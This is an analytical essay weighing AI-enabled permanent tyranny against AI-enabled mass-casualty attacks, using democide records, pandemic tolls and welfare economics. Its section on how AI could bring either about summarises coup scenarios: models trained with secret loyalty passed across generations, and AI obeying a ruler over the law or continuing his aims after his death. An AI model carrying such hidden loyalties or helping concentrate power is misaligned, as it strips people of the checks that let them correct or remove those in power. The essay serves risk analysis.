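# Comparing the severity of entrenched AI-enabled tyranny and AI-enabled mass-casualty attacks

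## The two outcomes and what makes one worse

Artificial intelligence could help a ruler hold power permanently, and it could help a small group kill a very large number of people. Researchers count both among the global catastrophic risks, meaning dangers that could seriously damage human well-being worldwide. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković (2008), covers both biological weapons and totalitarianism. Its chapter *The totalitarian threat*, by the economist Bryan Caplan (2008), is about the danger of a worldwide dictatorship.

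Whether tyranny or a mass-casualty attack would be worse matters in practice because precautions against one can make the other more likely. Restricting the strongest AI models to a few people makes it harder for a would-be killer to get help, but it gives those few people power over everyone else. The answer also depends on details that people often leave unstated, such as how long the tyranny lasts. Two people who share the same values can disagree about severity because one pictures forty years of dictatorship and the other a thousand.

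### Tyranny that nobody can remove

A totalitarian regime is a government that tries to control the whole of its subjects' lives through surveillance, violence and an imposed ideology. Italian fascist theorists such as Giovanni Gentile popularised the term in the 1920s and 1930s, and later writers applied it to the Soviet Union under Stalin. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Totalitarianism* defines it as a system both dictatorial and utopian, an ideal type that no real state matches perfectly. *Modern Nondemocratic Regimes*, by the political scientists Linz and Stepan, lists four features of such a regime. It has eliminated almost all independent political, economic and social life. It has a guiding ideology that promises a utopia. It mobilises people through compulsory organisations and campaigns. Its leaders rule without fixed limits, so even insiders cannot predict what will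 happen to them.

An ordinary autocracy lacks most of this. In what Linz and Stepan call an authoritarian regime, churches and private firms keep some independence, and the rulers have habits of mind rather than an ideology and use their power in fairly predictable ways. To see how rare the extreme type was, Linz and Stepan used Freedom House's yearly ratings of political rights and civil liberties in 167 countries from 1978 to 1987. They set aside 42 democracies. Of the remaining 125 countries, nine had the worst possible score on both scales every year. That count is rough because the scores measure freedom and not ideology, but by this measure the other 116 undemocratic countries fell short of the extreme.

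Ordinary autocracy, by contrast, is the system most people live under. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of political systems, reports that half the world's people lived in autocracies in 2005. The institute's estimate for the latest year is 74 percent, or around 6 billion people, according to the campaign group Democracy Without Borders. A definition of tyranny that included all autocracies would make the feared outcome something that three quarters of humanity already live with.

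An entrenched tyranny, or lock-in, is a repressive order that people inside and outside it can no longer remove. A long-lived regime is not necessarily entrenched. Franco's Spain was a stable authoritarian state for decades and became a democracy after he died. Even the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century turned out to be removable, or at least softened. Writing on Econlib in 2005, Caplan called their short lives the best thing one could say about them. He noted that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, that the Communist Party lost power there in 1991, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao.

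A coup is also distinct from a tyranny, which is a condition rather than an event. The political scientists Powell and Thyne, who keep a dataset of coups since 1950, define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other state elites to unseat the sitting executive. They count it as successful if the plotters hold power for seven days, so a successful coup may begin a lock-in or collapse in the second week.

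The severity of a tyranny also depends on what it leaves behind when it ends. In a passage of *The Precipice* (2020), reprinted in *Risks of stable totalitarianism* by the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Toby Ord counts an oppressive world order as an existential catastrophe only if entering it closes off almost all of humanity's potential. Such an order need not be unbreakable or last millions of years. But if humanity's earlier opportunities all remain once it has fallen, Ord calls it a dark age. So a tyranny can be impossible to remove for centuries, and the world can still recover afterward.

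An entrenched tyranny could also be more or less cruel than past ones. In the opening of *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan writes that totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, and that only a small fraction of the brutality was necessary to keep power. Most of it served to turn ordinary people into willing servants. A ruler whose machines do the work needs willing servants less. He might therefore be milder than Stalin, or he might be crueller because he no longer depends on anyone's cooperation.

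### The attack and its neighbours

A mass-casualty attack is a deliberate act, such as the release of an engineered pathogen, that kills at least 100,000 people. This threshold is a convention. It is about 7,000 times the death toll of the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, in which the cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas that killed 14 people and injured hundreds.

A natural pandemic can kill as many people as a biological attack, or more, but nobody causes it deliberately. Someone who thinks murder is worse than an equal number of deaths by misfortune will therefore judge the attack more severe at the same death toll, while someone who counts only deaths will not. A group that has succeeded in one attack can also try again.

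### How AI could bring about either one

Every dictator so far has depended on other people. Soldiers have to fight, officials have to administer, workers have to turn up, and any of them can refuse. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe this human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders as a crucial check on power throughout history, and they argue that sufficiently advanced AI would take it away. (They use "coup" more widely than Powell and Thyne do, since their plotters include the heads of AI companies.)

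The simplest route to a coup is through AI that is openly loyal to one leader. A head of state presses for military robots and administrative systems that obey him, and in a crisis the safeguards are added late or not at all. In one scenario, the developers train the robots to follow both the law and the commander-in-chief without settling which comes first. The loyalty could also be secret. The head of a leading AI company tells an obedient AI workforce to build a hidden allegiance into the next generation of models, each generation passes it on to the next, and eventually the armed forces buy the result. Or a few people might keep for themselves AI abilities in weapons design, hacking and strategy that nobody else can match. The plotters would not need the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other forces stayed in barracks.

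A lock-in requires a regime to keep power as well as take it. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* (updated December 2025), Hadshar argues that such a regime would be hard to reverse. Strikes and uprisings would become less effective once people had no labour to withhold and no force to match the machines. AI systems could keep pursuing a ruler's aims after the ruler's death, and a single world power would have no foreign enemies. These last two points matter because, on Caplan's reading of history, totalitarian regimes ended when foreign armies defeated them or successors relaxed their grip. How far the technology could make a regime permanent is a separate technical question.

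The process doesn't have to start with a coup, either. Hadshar thinks a government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would lose its selfish reasons to look after its citizens, and that people who depended on subtly biased AI advisers might not notice. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a related argument about existing autocracies in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He writes that powerful AI could read the world's electronic communications and compile a complete list of everyone who disagrees with the government, including those who have never said so openly. He adds that lock-in doesn't require a world government, because several rival powers could each repress their own populations, which would have no powerful AI of their own to resist with.

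All this assumes AI much more capable than the systems of 2025. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar say they have in mind systems that surpass the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power. Hadshar also notes that the danger might not appear, because rivals might catch up with the leading developer, voters and the press might fight back in time, or a would-be tyrant might distrust AI that could turn on him. In the later version of *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, 80,000 Hours does not think a lock-in particularly likely. These are good reasons to consider AI-enabled tyranny less probable, but not less severe if it happens.

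AI would contribute to an attack by spreading an ability instead of concentrating it. Amodei observes that mass killing takes both motive and skill, and that few people have both. Someone with the training to cause a plague usually has a career, a settled temperament and a lot to lose. Exceptions are rare, though the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins seems to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001. An AI model with expert knowledge that could coach a beginner for weeks would give the skill to people who have only the motive. Amodei reports that, by Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025, AI models might already have been doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. This is a company's estimate of how much the models help with tasks, and no one has carried out such an attack.

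He also gives what he considers the best objection to his own view, which is that a disturbed loner may lack the patience for a project of months, may dislike a weapon that could infect him, and may want to choose his victims. Amodei grants that, by luck, nobody may continue to have both the motive and the ability, and he would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become possible. But he does not want to rely on luck when a single successful attack could cause millions of casualties or more.

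### Severity, probability and a loaded comparison

Severity is how bad an outcome would be if it happened, regardless of how likely it is. Expected loss is severity multiplied by probability. People often confuse the two, so "worse" can mean either more severe or higher in expected loss. The severity ratio is how many times more severe an entrenched tyranny would be than one mass-casualty attack.

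The link between them is simple. Write *S* for severity and *p* for probability, with *T* for the tyranny and *A* for the attack. The tyranny has the larger expected loss when

*S*(*T*) / *S*(*A*) > *p*(*A*) / *p*(*T*).

If, for illustration, an attack were twenty times as likely as entrenched tyranny over the next century, tyranny would have to be more than twenty times as bad to deserve greater concern. If it were only five times as bad, it would be the worse outcome but have the smaller expected loss. The two probabilities must cover the same period, and because attacks can recur, *p*(*A*) should be the expected number of attacks rather than the chance of at least one.

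Caplan's forecast shows how easily people confuse probability, severity and permanence. On Econlib (2008) he repeats his estimate of a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government emerges within the next thousand years and lasts a thousand years or more. He also says this would be "very bad", but puts no number on the severity. 80,000 Hours, which thinks the risk much lower, restates his figure as a 5 percent risk of *perpetual* totalitarianism. But his estimate includes regimes that eventually end, and on many views the difference between those and a permanent one matters more than everything else in the comparison.

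The usual question, whether a permanent tyranny is worse than a recoverable attack, has the same problem. Calling one permanent and the other recoverable partly decides the answer, because almost any view that counts duration will judge an endless harm worse than one that heals. But a tyranny may fall, as the Soviet one did, and an attack may allow no recovery. Amodei takes seriously a 2024 warning from a group of scientists about a kind of synthetic organism that could, in the worst case, destroy all life on Earth, though the science is very uncertain. Most people would reverse their answer if the comparison were between a forty-year dictatorship and an attack with no survivors.

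### Five cases

A fair comparison therefore has to state size and length on both sides. Five cases do so.

| Case | Who suffers it | Length | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-country tyranny | 500 million people at a time | 100 years | 50 billion years of life under the regime |
| World tyranny | 8 billion people at a time | 1,000 years | 8 trillion years of life under the regime |
| Severe attack | 10 million dead | Recovery time left open | About 1 person in 800 |
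| Catastrophic attack | 800 million dead | Recovery time left open | 1 person in 10 |
| Extinction | Everyone alive, about 8 billion | For ever | No later generations |

The figures for the two tyrannies assume a constant population. By stipulation, nobody can remove either regime during its hundred or thousand years, after which it ends through decay or an outside shock. The scenarios don't specify how harsh either regime is, or whether the world tyranny is an existential catastrophe or a very long dark age in Ord's sense. They also don't specify whether the survivors rebuild after attacks that kill 800 million people.

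The cases differ on five questions, and their ranking is not the same on all of them. One question is how many people die. The definitions of the attacks include a death toll, but those of the tyrannies do not. The Khmer Rouge murdered a quarter of all Cambodians in about four years. A regime that killed the same share of 500 million people would kill 125 million, far more than the severe attack and far fewer than the catastrophic one. A regime that killed few people would kill fewer than either attack.

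The quality of people's lives under tyranny is harder to judge. Whether fifty billion person-years under tyranny are worse than ten million early deaths depends on how much worse tyranny makes each year. Tyranny would not necessarily make people miserable. Hadshar acknowledges, without finding the point very persuasive, that AI could make a politically powerless population richer than today's richest people if the rulers chose to share.

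The longer an outcome lasts, the more its yearly losses add up and the more its victims are people born after it began. Almost everyone who lives under the world tyranny is in that position. Extinction is the extreme case, because apart from the 8 billion who die, those who lose by it never exist. How much a person cares about either case will depend heavily on what they think we owe to people not yet born.

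The outcomes also differ in which futures they rule out. Extinction rules out every future for humanity. A tyranny rules out other ways of living and other moral views, and Hadshar asks her readers to imagine the blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians as permanent policy. A severe attack short of extinction might leave all of humanity's options open, despite the many deaths.

The last question is which rights are violated, and by whom. An attacker kills his victims in one act, and the survivors keep their vote, their courts and their freedom to speak unless governments take these away in response. A tyranny violates the rights of all its subjects every day, including those who are fed, housed and never beaten. People who think that having political power over one's own life is valuable in itself will consider this a grave harm even if nobody dies from it.

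## Deaths under totalitarian regimes and deaths in pandemics

The best guide to how many people an entrenched tyranny would kill is the record of past regimes. The American political scientist R. J. Rummel compiled this record, counting what he called democide, the killing of unarmed people by a government. Democide includes genocide, political executions, and deaths in prisons or labour camps whose officials did not care whether the inmates lived. It excludes the deaths of soldiers in battle and of civilians when an army attacks a military target.

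### Rummel's totals and how he built them

Rummel (1994), in *Death by Government*, estimated that democide (murder by governments) killed 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, more than four times the number who died in battle in those years. The Soviet Union (62 million), the People's Republic of China (35 million) and Nazi Germany (21 million) account for about 70% of the total.

Rummel worked from other people's published estimates. In *20th Century Democide*, he counts more than 8,100 of them, from over a thousand sources. He deliberately included propaganda because he wanted the most extreme figures from each side. For each kind of killing he took the lowest and highest estimates, then added up all the lows and all the highs. He reasoned that the truth almost certainly lay between the two sums, since hundreds of estimates were unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. He chose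 a middle figure within that range by judgement, guided by the specialists he trusted.

Rummel's estimates for communist China range from 6 million to 103 million deaths, with a middle figure of 35,236,000. That figure looks exact only because it is a sum of many smaller guesses, as Rummel acknowledged. He wrote that he would be amazed if later research came within even 10 percent of his figures.

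On a page of his website also titled *20th Century Democide*, Rummel raised his total for the century from 174 million to 262 million. The increase consists of 38 million deaths in Mao's famine and 50 million in European colonies, where he had earlier counted less than a million.

His critics think the middle figures are too high. Dulić (2004), in *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, checked Rummel's figure of about 1.1 million for communist Yugoslavia. Dulić found that the estimates behind it rested largely on hearsay and on claims by highly biased authors. Demographic research in the former Yugoslavia pointed to a much lower toll, and the figure did not fit Rummel's own data on the country's missing population. Dulić also rejected the assumption that exaggerations and underestimates cancel out. One reason to agree is that an estimate can fall short by no more than the true toll but can overshoot by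 any amount, so a midpoint between extremes tends to be too high.

The genocide scholar Barbara Harff complained in 1996 that Rummel almost always favoured the highest guesses. She has since defended him, arguing that nobody can collect unimpeachable data on mass killing worldwide and that a search for broad patterns does not need exact numbers. That defence works for Rummel's main claim, that unchecked governments kill far more people than democracies do. It helps less when two outcomes are close in size, because a fourfold error can reverse their ranking.

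### What each count includes

Historians usually put the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust at about six million. Harff uses 5.5 million for everyone the Nazis killed because of their ethnic, racial, religious or national group, including Roma. Rummel's figure for Nazi Germany is 21 million, nearly four times Harff's. Most of the difference comes from his genocide count of 16.3 million, and the other 4.6 million are killings he includes under the wider category of democide.

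Rummel estimates that 600,000 to 3 million people died in Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, most likely 2 million, out of a population of 6.4 million. Harff first used estimates of 1.9 million to 3 million, but lowered hers to between 1.2 and 1.3 million after reading a CIA demographic study. By Harff's revised estimate and Rummel's most likely figure, the regime killed between about a fifth and a third of the population in under four years.

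Estimates differ most for the Soviet Union. Rummel's *61,911,000 Victims* gives a range of 28 million to 127 million deaths for 1917 to 1987. It comes from a book he published in 1990, just before historians gained access to the Soviet archives. Those archives record about 800,000 executions between 1921 and 1953. Adding the recorded deaths in labour camps and deportations brings the total to roughly 3.3 million. The famine of the early 1930s killed perhaps another 5.5 to 8.7 million people, which brings the toll for Stalin's rule to between 9 and 12 million. The records must have missed some victims, but probably not most of them. Rummel attributes almost 40 million deaths to the labour camps alone, while the archives show fewer than 2 million.

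Rummel's count of people deliberately killed by the Soviet state includes about 5 million Ukrainian peasants who starved in 1932 and 1933. Historians still disagree about whether Stalin meant to starve them or did not care. The same question applies to a much larger number of deaths in China. Estimates of the deaths in the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, a forced drive to industrialise and to collectivise farming, range from under 4 million to 55 million.

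Rummel originally estimated 27 million famine deaths under Mao and excluded them all from his total. He believed that local officials had exaggerated their harvests, that Mao therefore had not known people were starving, and that the government began importing food once its own investigators reported the truth. He changed his mind in a 2005 statement, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted as *Democide* (2005). A biography of Mao by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday had persuaded him that Mao knew from the beginning. He added their full figure of 38 million, which roughly doubled his toll for the People's Republic. The addition therefore depends on a claim about what Mao knew, taken from a book whose use of evidence many China scholars have criticised.

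A fair comparison of deaths should include people who died in famines under a tyranny and would have lived under a different government. Whether the regime intended those deaths matters to someone who thinks murder is worse than recklessness, but it doesn't affect the number who died. Demographers measure pandemic deaths in much the same way, by counting all deaths above the normal level, whatever cause the death certificate gives.

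### Three pandemics

No one has carried out a biological attack on the scale of the cases considered here, so natural pandemics are the closest comparison. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to three-fifths of Europeans between 1347 and 1351, or 25 to 50 million people. Estimates of deaths from the 1918 to 1920 influenza pandemic range from about 17 million to 100 million, or 1 to 5 percent of the world's population. For COVID-19, the World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, about 0.2 percent of the world's population. Estimates that include later years reach 20 to 30 million.

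The severe attack would kill 10 million people, fewer than COVID-19 killed in two years. The catastrophic attack would kill one person in ten, at least twice the share of the population that the 1918 influenza killed, but far less than the share of Europe's population that the Black Death killed.

Death tolls for older pandemics are no more reliable than Rummel's. In *Can we estimate crisis death tolls by subtracting total population estimates?*, Gaddy and Gargiulo examine a method behind prominent figures for the Black Death, the 1918 influenza and the Chinese famine. The method projects the population forward from before the crisis and backward from after it, and treats the gap between the two as the number of dead. In simulations and in comparisons with better methods, the results were often wrong by large and unpredictable margins, because small errors in the assumed growth rate can greatly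 change the toll. China had about 650 million people in 1959, so an error of half a percentage point a year would shift the toll by almost 10 million over three years.

### How long a tyranny would take to match an attack

Rummel's tables give each regime's killing as a yearly percentage of its own population, which converts easily into deaths per million subjects per year. For the Soviet Union the rate is 0.42 percent, or 4,200 per million. If an attack kills *D* people, and a regime with *N* subjects kills a fraction *r* of them each year, the regime matches the attack after

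*t* = *D* / (*r* × *N*) years.

A tyranny over 500 million people that killed at the Soviet rate would kill 2.1 million a year, exceeding the severe attack's 10 million deaths in just under five years. The table repeats the calculation for other rates, assuming that births keep the population constant. It gives two rates for China, one excluding deaths from Mao's famine and one including Rummel's figure of 38 million for them. The last row is a rough guess for a harsh autocracy that doesn't commit mass killing. Harff notes that Saudi Arabia, one of the most authoritarian states in the world, executes only hundreds of people. If that means 350 a year in a country of 35 million, the annual rate is 10 per million.

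| Rate of killing | Deaths per million subjects per year | One country (500 million): time to 10 million deaths | One country: time to 800 million deaths | World (8 billion): time to 10 million deaths | World: time to 800 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khmer Rouge, 1975–79 | 81,600 | 3 months | Not possible | 6 days | 15 months |
| Soviet Union, 1917–87 | 4,200 | 5 years | 380 years | 4 months | 24 years |
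| Soviet Union, Rummel's lowest estimate | 1,800 | 11 years | 890 years | 8 months | 56 years |
| China, 1949–87, with the famine | 2,500 | 8 years | 640 years | 6 months | 40 years |
| China, 1949–87, without it | 1,200 | 17 years | 1,300 years | 1 year | 83 years |
| Harsh autocracy | 10 | 2,000 years | 160,000 years | 125 years | 10,000 years |

There is no figure for 800 million deaths in one country at the Khmer Rouge's rate of killing because the regime would run short of people. Without births, it would kill four-fifths of its subjects within twenty years.

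The one-country tyranny lasts a hundred years. At any of the four Soviet and Chinese rates, it kills several times as many people as the severe attack but fewer than the catastrophic one. To match the catastrophic attack, it would have to kill 16,000 people per million every year, about four times Rummel's middle Soviet rate. The world tyranny lasts a thousand years and has sixteen times as many subjects. At the Soviet and Chinese rates, it passes the catastrophic attack within about a lifetime, and by the end it has killed more people than extinction would kill today. The harsh autocracy kills 80 million people over the thousand years, more than the severe attack and a tenth as many as the catastrophic one.

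These rates leave out foreign victims. Only about 760,000 of Nazi Germany's 21 million victims were its own citizens, so its rate per subject looks low. A one-country tyranny that went to war could kill far more people than one would expect from the table. A world tyranny's rate would include all its victims, because everyone would be its subject.

### Whether a permanent regime would keep killing

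The table also assumes that the killing never slows, but in the twentieth century it did. In *Democide Through the Years*, Rummel found that totalitarian regimes did most of their killing when they seized power and began destroying the old society. Within several years to about a decade, the original revolutionaries died or were purged, and less fanatical successors gave up the unworkable plans. For about thirty years after the Second World War, the number of people under totalitarian rule stayed near its peak while the killing declined.

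In the Soviet case, the violent period lasted much longer than "founding years" suggests, and the worst of it began more than a decade after the revolution. Rummel's *Lethal Politics* (1990) attributes 3.3 million deaths to the civil war, 2.2 million to the comparatively quiet years from 1923 to 1928, about 50 million to Stalin's rule from 1929 to 1953, and 6.9 million to the 34 years after his death.

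Suppose, then, that a permanent regime has one violent period as bad as Stalin's and afterwards kills at the rate of the harsh autocracy. Rummel estimated that Stalin's rule killed at least 42 million Soviet citizens, a quarter of a population of about 170 million. A world tyranny that killed the same share would kill 2 billion people, two and a half times the toll of the catastrophic attack. The archival figures of 9 to 12 million put the share at 5 to 7 percent. A world tyranny would then kill roughly 420 to 560 million people in its violent period and about 80 million more in the centuries that followed, fewer in total than the catastrophic attack. The choice of estimate can therefore determine which of the two kills more, although Rummel argued that his uncertainty hardly mattered because there is no moral difference between murdering 20 million people and murdering 60 million.

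There is good reason to expect a secure regime to kill fewer people than this. In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan traces the mass killing to the aim of remaking human nature. People do not want to change, so the ruler has to threaten them, and he makes the threats believable by carrying them out on a huge scale. The regime imprisons or murders those who cannot change, such as aristocrats, who cannot acquire working-class parents. A ruler who wanted only to stay in power would not have this reason to kill.

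Better information might also reduce the number of victims. In the 1930s Moscow sent local police quotas of enemies to shoot, and officers who ran out of suspects shot petty criminals and even wives and mothers who came to ask about arrested relatives. A government that could identify its real opponents would not need quotas, though it might still decide to kill all of those opponents.

The research Harff reviews points to similar conclusions about when governments kill. Genocides often follow abrupt changes of power, when new leaders suppress their opponents. Mass killing is also more likely when a regime faces a serious armed challenge or holds an ideology that excludes part of the population. She thinks a government's power permits mass killing but is not its root cause. A regime that nobody can challenge lacks one of the usual motives for mass killing, but a sudden AI-enabled coup would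 be the kind of abrupt change that genocides often follow.

The strongest reason for doubt is that the killing fell in the Soviet Union after Stalin died and in China after Mao died because their successors had different aims. An AI system that kept pursuing a ruler's aims after his death would prevent that change. If the ruler were like Stalin, the violent period might not end with him. A lock-in could therefore preserve a mild regime or a murderous one, and regimes that did change hands provide little evidence about which is more likely.

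A ruler who no longer needs his subjects' labour would have less reason to keep them alive. The historical evidence that rulers' dependence on others protects their subjects is mixed. The Khmer Rouge needed peasants to grow rice and still killed between a fifth and a third of the population. But rulers have also depended on officials, and that dependence may have saved lives. In Rummel's revised account of the Chinese famine, Mao wanted to take even more food from the countryside, and a meeting of 7,000 senior party members overruled him. If AI systems had carried out his orders, he would not have needed the members' agreement.

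Such a regime could cause mass death without deciding to kill anyone. About 8,000 in every million people die each year. If a government that had no use for its people let hospitals and food supplies decay until that number rose by a quarter, the extra 2,000 deaths per million each year would come close to Rummel's rate for China, including the famine. But if AI greatly improved medicine and the ruler gave his subjects access to it, a tyranny could prevent more deaths than it caused, and would look better than no tyranny on a count of deaths alone.

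## The welfare cost of repression compared with the cost of death

Death counts leave out the harm that a tyranny does to people it does not kill. Rummel's totals, for example, exclude someone who lives under surveillance for forty years and dies naturally at eighty. To compare that person's loss with the loss of someone killed in an attack, economists need a unit that measures both lower quality of life and shorter life. They have several such units, but some barely reflect repression.

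### Measuring a worse life against a shorter one

Governments often value preventing a death in money, based on what people will pay to make their own death slightly less likely. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,180 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $11.8 million. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, report that this was the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending against global disasters. Economists estimate what people will pay to reduce their risk by asking them directly, or by looking at what they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs.

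Health economists often use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, instead. One QALY is a year in full health, and a year in poor health counts as a fraction of one, so ten years at half of full health make five QALYs. The unit works well for choosing between medical treatments but badly for measuring the harm of tyranny, because a person whom the secret police follow to work every day loses no QALYs if they stay healthy.

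A WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. Researchers ask people how satisfied they are with their lives as a whole, and anything that changes the answer counts, including illness, unemployment and fear of arrest. If a regime lowers the satisfaction of 1,000 people from 7 to 6 for ten years, the population loses 10,000 WELLBYs.

Putting a death on the same scale also requires a neutral point, the level of satisfaction at which being alive is neither better nor worse for a person than being dead. If someone would have lived another 35 years at 7 out of 10, and the neutral point is 2, the loss from their death is 35 × 5 = 175 WELLBYs. With a neutral point of 0 the loss is 245, and with a neutral point of 5 it is only 70. Proposed neutral points range from 0 to 5, and surveys do not easily settle which is right, because a respondent who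 answers "0, completely dissatisfied" may not mean that life is as bad as death.

The neutral point affects the welfare loss from a death but not the loss from repression, which depends only on the difference in welfare between living with and without repression. So the higher someone sets the neutral point, the worse a tyranny looks compared with an attack.

### What repression takes from a year of life

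Researchers can't trust answers to life-satisfaction surveys in a totalitarian state, so they rely on evidence about particular parts of repression, such as the loss of elections or the use of police informers, and from people who no longer live under it.

Health is the easiest part to measure. *The relationships between democratic experience, adult health, and cause-specific mortality* (Bollyky, Templin and colleagues, 2019) examines 15 countries that became democracies between 1980 and 2000 and stayed democratic. It compares each with a weighted average of countries that remained autocracies throughout, matched on income, schooling and child mortality, among other things. Ten years after the change, life expectancy at age 15, excluding HIV, was 3 percent higher in the new democracies than in the comparison groups. If a 15-year-old could otherwise expect 57 more years, that is an extra 1.7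 years. Valued at 5 points a year and spread over a 72-year life, the gain is about 0.12 points a year for each person.

This figure may be too high. The improvement began in the first year, sooner than a new government could rebuild a health service, so something else may have changed at the same time. At least four earlier studies found no clear link between democracy and the deaths of infants and children. Ethiopia, Myanmar, Rwanda and Uganda all added ten years or more to life expectancy between 1996 and 2016, with a lot of foreign aid and without fair elections. Bollyky and colleagues reply that donors pay for vaccines and malaria control, whereas preventing deaths from heart disease takes a working health system. Rulers who face voters, they argue, have more reason to build one. When they removed free and fair elections from their measure of democracy, its link with deaths from heart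 disease was no longer statistically significant.

Surveillance also does damage that outlasts the regime. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had more informers in some regions than in others. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) used this variation, including differences across administrative borders, to separate the effect of spying from other regional differences. Where the Stasi had more informers, people trusted each other and public institutions less after reunification. The 2019 version of the paper also reports lower incomes, higher unemployment and less self-employment in these places. The 2016 version reports that people there took less part in social life and that more of them moved away throughout the 1990s and 2000s.

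These comparisons are between more and less heavily watched regions of the same dictatorship, so they cannot measure the harm of being watched compared with not being watched. They do show that estimates of lost welfare should include harm that continues after a regime falls.

Surveys can also be used to estimate how much income people would accept in exchange for free elections. Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023), in *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, showed about 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States seven pairs of imaginary societies. The societies differed at random in whether they held free elections, in public health insurance, in inequality and in the respondent's own income. Respondents' ratings implied that making up for the loss of free elections would take extra income equal to 168 percent of the country's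 average income in Brazil, 219 percent in the United States and 236 percent in France. But the incomes on offer ranged only from 0.8 to 1.25 times the average, so these figures extrapolate far beyond any choice that respondents faced.

In a later experiment in eight countries, the same researchers offered people a wider range of incomes and added safety from crime. *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World* (Adserà, Arenas and Boix, 2026), a discussion paper not yet peer reviewed, puts the median price of free elections at 170 percent of average monthly income in Argentina, 119 percent in the United States, 46 percent in urban India and 27 percent in urban China. The American figure is little more than half the earlier one. Differences between countries accounted for over half of the explained variation in how much people valued elections, compared with less than a third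 for income and safety. Singaporeans cared more about safety than anything else in the experiment. This complicates the case against tyranny, since a police state may well make people safer from crime.

These prices can be roughly converted into points of life satisfaction. Surveys within countries tend to find that doubling someone's income goes with a rise of about 0.1 to 0.3 points. The American price is slightly more than one doubling of income, so losing elections would lower an American's life satisfaction by about 0.1 to 0.3 points for each year without them. The Chinese price converts to a loss of 0.03 to 0.1 points.

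The COVID-19 pandemic created a direct trade-off between liberty and lives. Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues (2023), in *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis*, collected about 550,000 survey responses in 15 countries. In one survey, they asked people how many lives a policy would have to save, out of 100 fellow citizens who would otherwise die of the disease, before they would support it. The average answer was 49 for tracking the phones of infected people and 55 for tracking everyone's. Explaining how fast infections multiply made people more worried about the epidemic and lowered these numbers by about 11 and 14.

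If respondents had in mind something like the pandemic's actual toll in its first two years, about 2,000 deaths per million people, they were requiring tracking to save roughly 1,000 lives per million people tracked. At 175 WELLBYs per death, that implies a total loss from tracking of 0.17 points per person. Most people who died of COVID-19 were old, and at ten lost years per death the loss falls to 0.05. The average answer was near 50 on a scale that runs to 100, which we would also expect from people with no settled opinion, so it is weak evidence for any exact figure.

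East Germans seem to offer the most relevant comparison. In the early 1990s they rated their lives about a point lower than West Germans did, and most of that gap closed over the next decades. The gap is a poor measure of the harm done by dictatorship, because the dictatorship had already ended and East Germans were living through mass unemployment and the collapse of their industries. Their later recovery owed a good deal to rising incomes.

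Escapes from East Germany show how much some people would risk to leave. About 100 people died trying to flee across the Berlin Wall and about 5,000 made it, which puts the risk of death near 2 percent. Someone who accepts a 2 percent chance of losing a life worth 5 points a year above neutral must expect life on the other side to be better by at least 0.1 points a year. Many more people went to prison for trying, so the total risk was higher. On the other hand, those who fled were probably the people the regime had hurt most, and West Germany offered higher wages as well as freedom, so their choices don't show how much they valued freedom alone.

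Most of these methods give losses of between a twentieth and a third of a point a year. Each covers only part of what a totalitarian regime does. The regime does all of it at once, and its people also live with prison and the fear of denunciation. A loss of one point a year is therefore a plausible guess for a harsh regime, though none of these studies measured it.

### The two outcomes in WELLBYs

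If repression lowers each subject's life satisfaction by one point, the one-country tyranny, with 500 million subjects for 100 years, reduces welfare by 50 billion WELLBYs. If each death is a loss of 175 WELLBYs, the severe attack, which kills 10 million people, reduces welfare by 1.75 billion, and the catastrophic attack, which kills 800 million, by 140 billion. So the tyranny is about 29 times as bad as the severe attack and a little over a third as bad as the catastrophic one.

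Let *d* be the points each subject loses per year, *P* the number of subjects and *T* the length of the regime in years. Let *D* be the number of people an attack kills, *y* the years each of them loses, *s* their life satisfaction and *n* the neutral point. The tyranny is worse when

*d* × *P* × *T* > *D* × *y* × (*s* − *n*).

The table shows how large *d* must be for the two sides to match if each person killed loses 35 years of a life they would have rated 7. The last column compares the world tyranny (8 billion people for 1,000 years) with the deaths of all 8 billion people now alive.

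| Neutral point | WELLBYs lost per death | One-country tyranny matches severe attack | One-country tyranny matches catastrophic attack | World tyranny matches death of everyone alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 245 | 0.05 points a year | 3.9 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 175 | 0.04 | 2.8 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 70 | 0.01 | 1.1 | 0.07 |

Almost all the estimates of the welfare loss from repression are at least as high as the figures for the severe attack. The exception is the low end of the Chinese estimate, which covers only elections. For the one-country tyranny to match the catastrophic attack, repression would have to lower each subject's life satisfaction by 2.8 points, which is close to the gap in average life satisfaction between the Nordic countries and much of sub-Saharan Africa. The two are close in severity only if the neutral point is high. A loss of less than 0.03 points a year is enough for the world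 tyranny to outweigh the catastrophic attack, whatever the neutral point.

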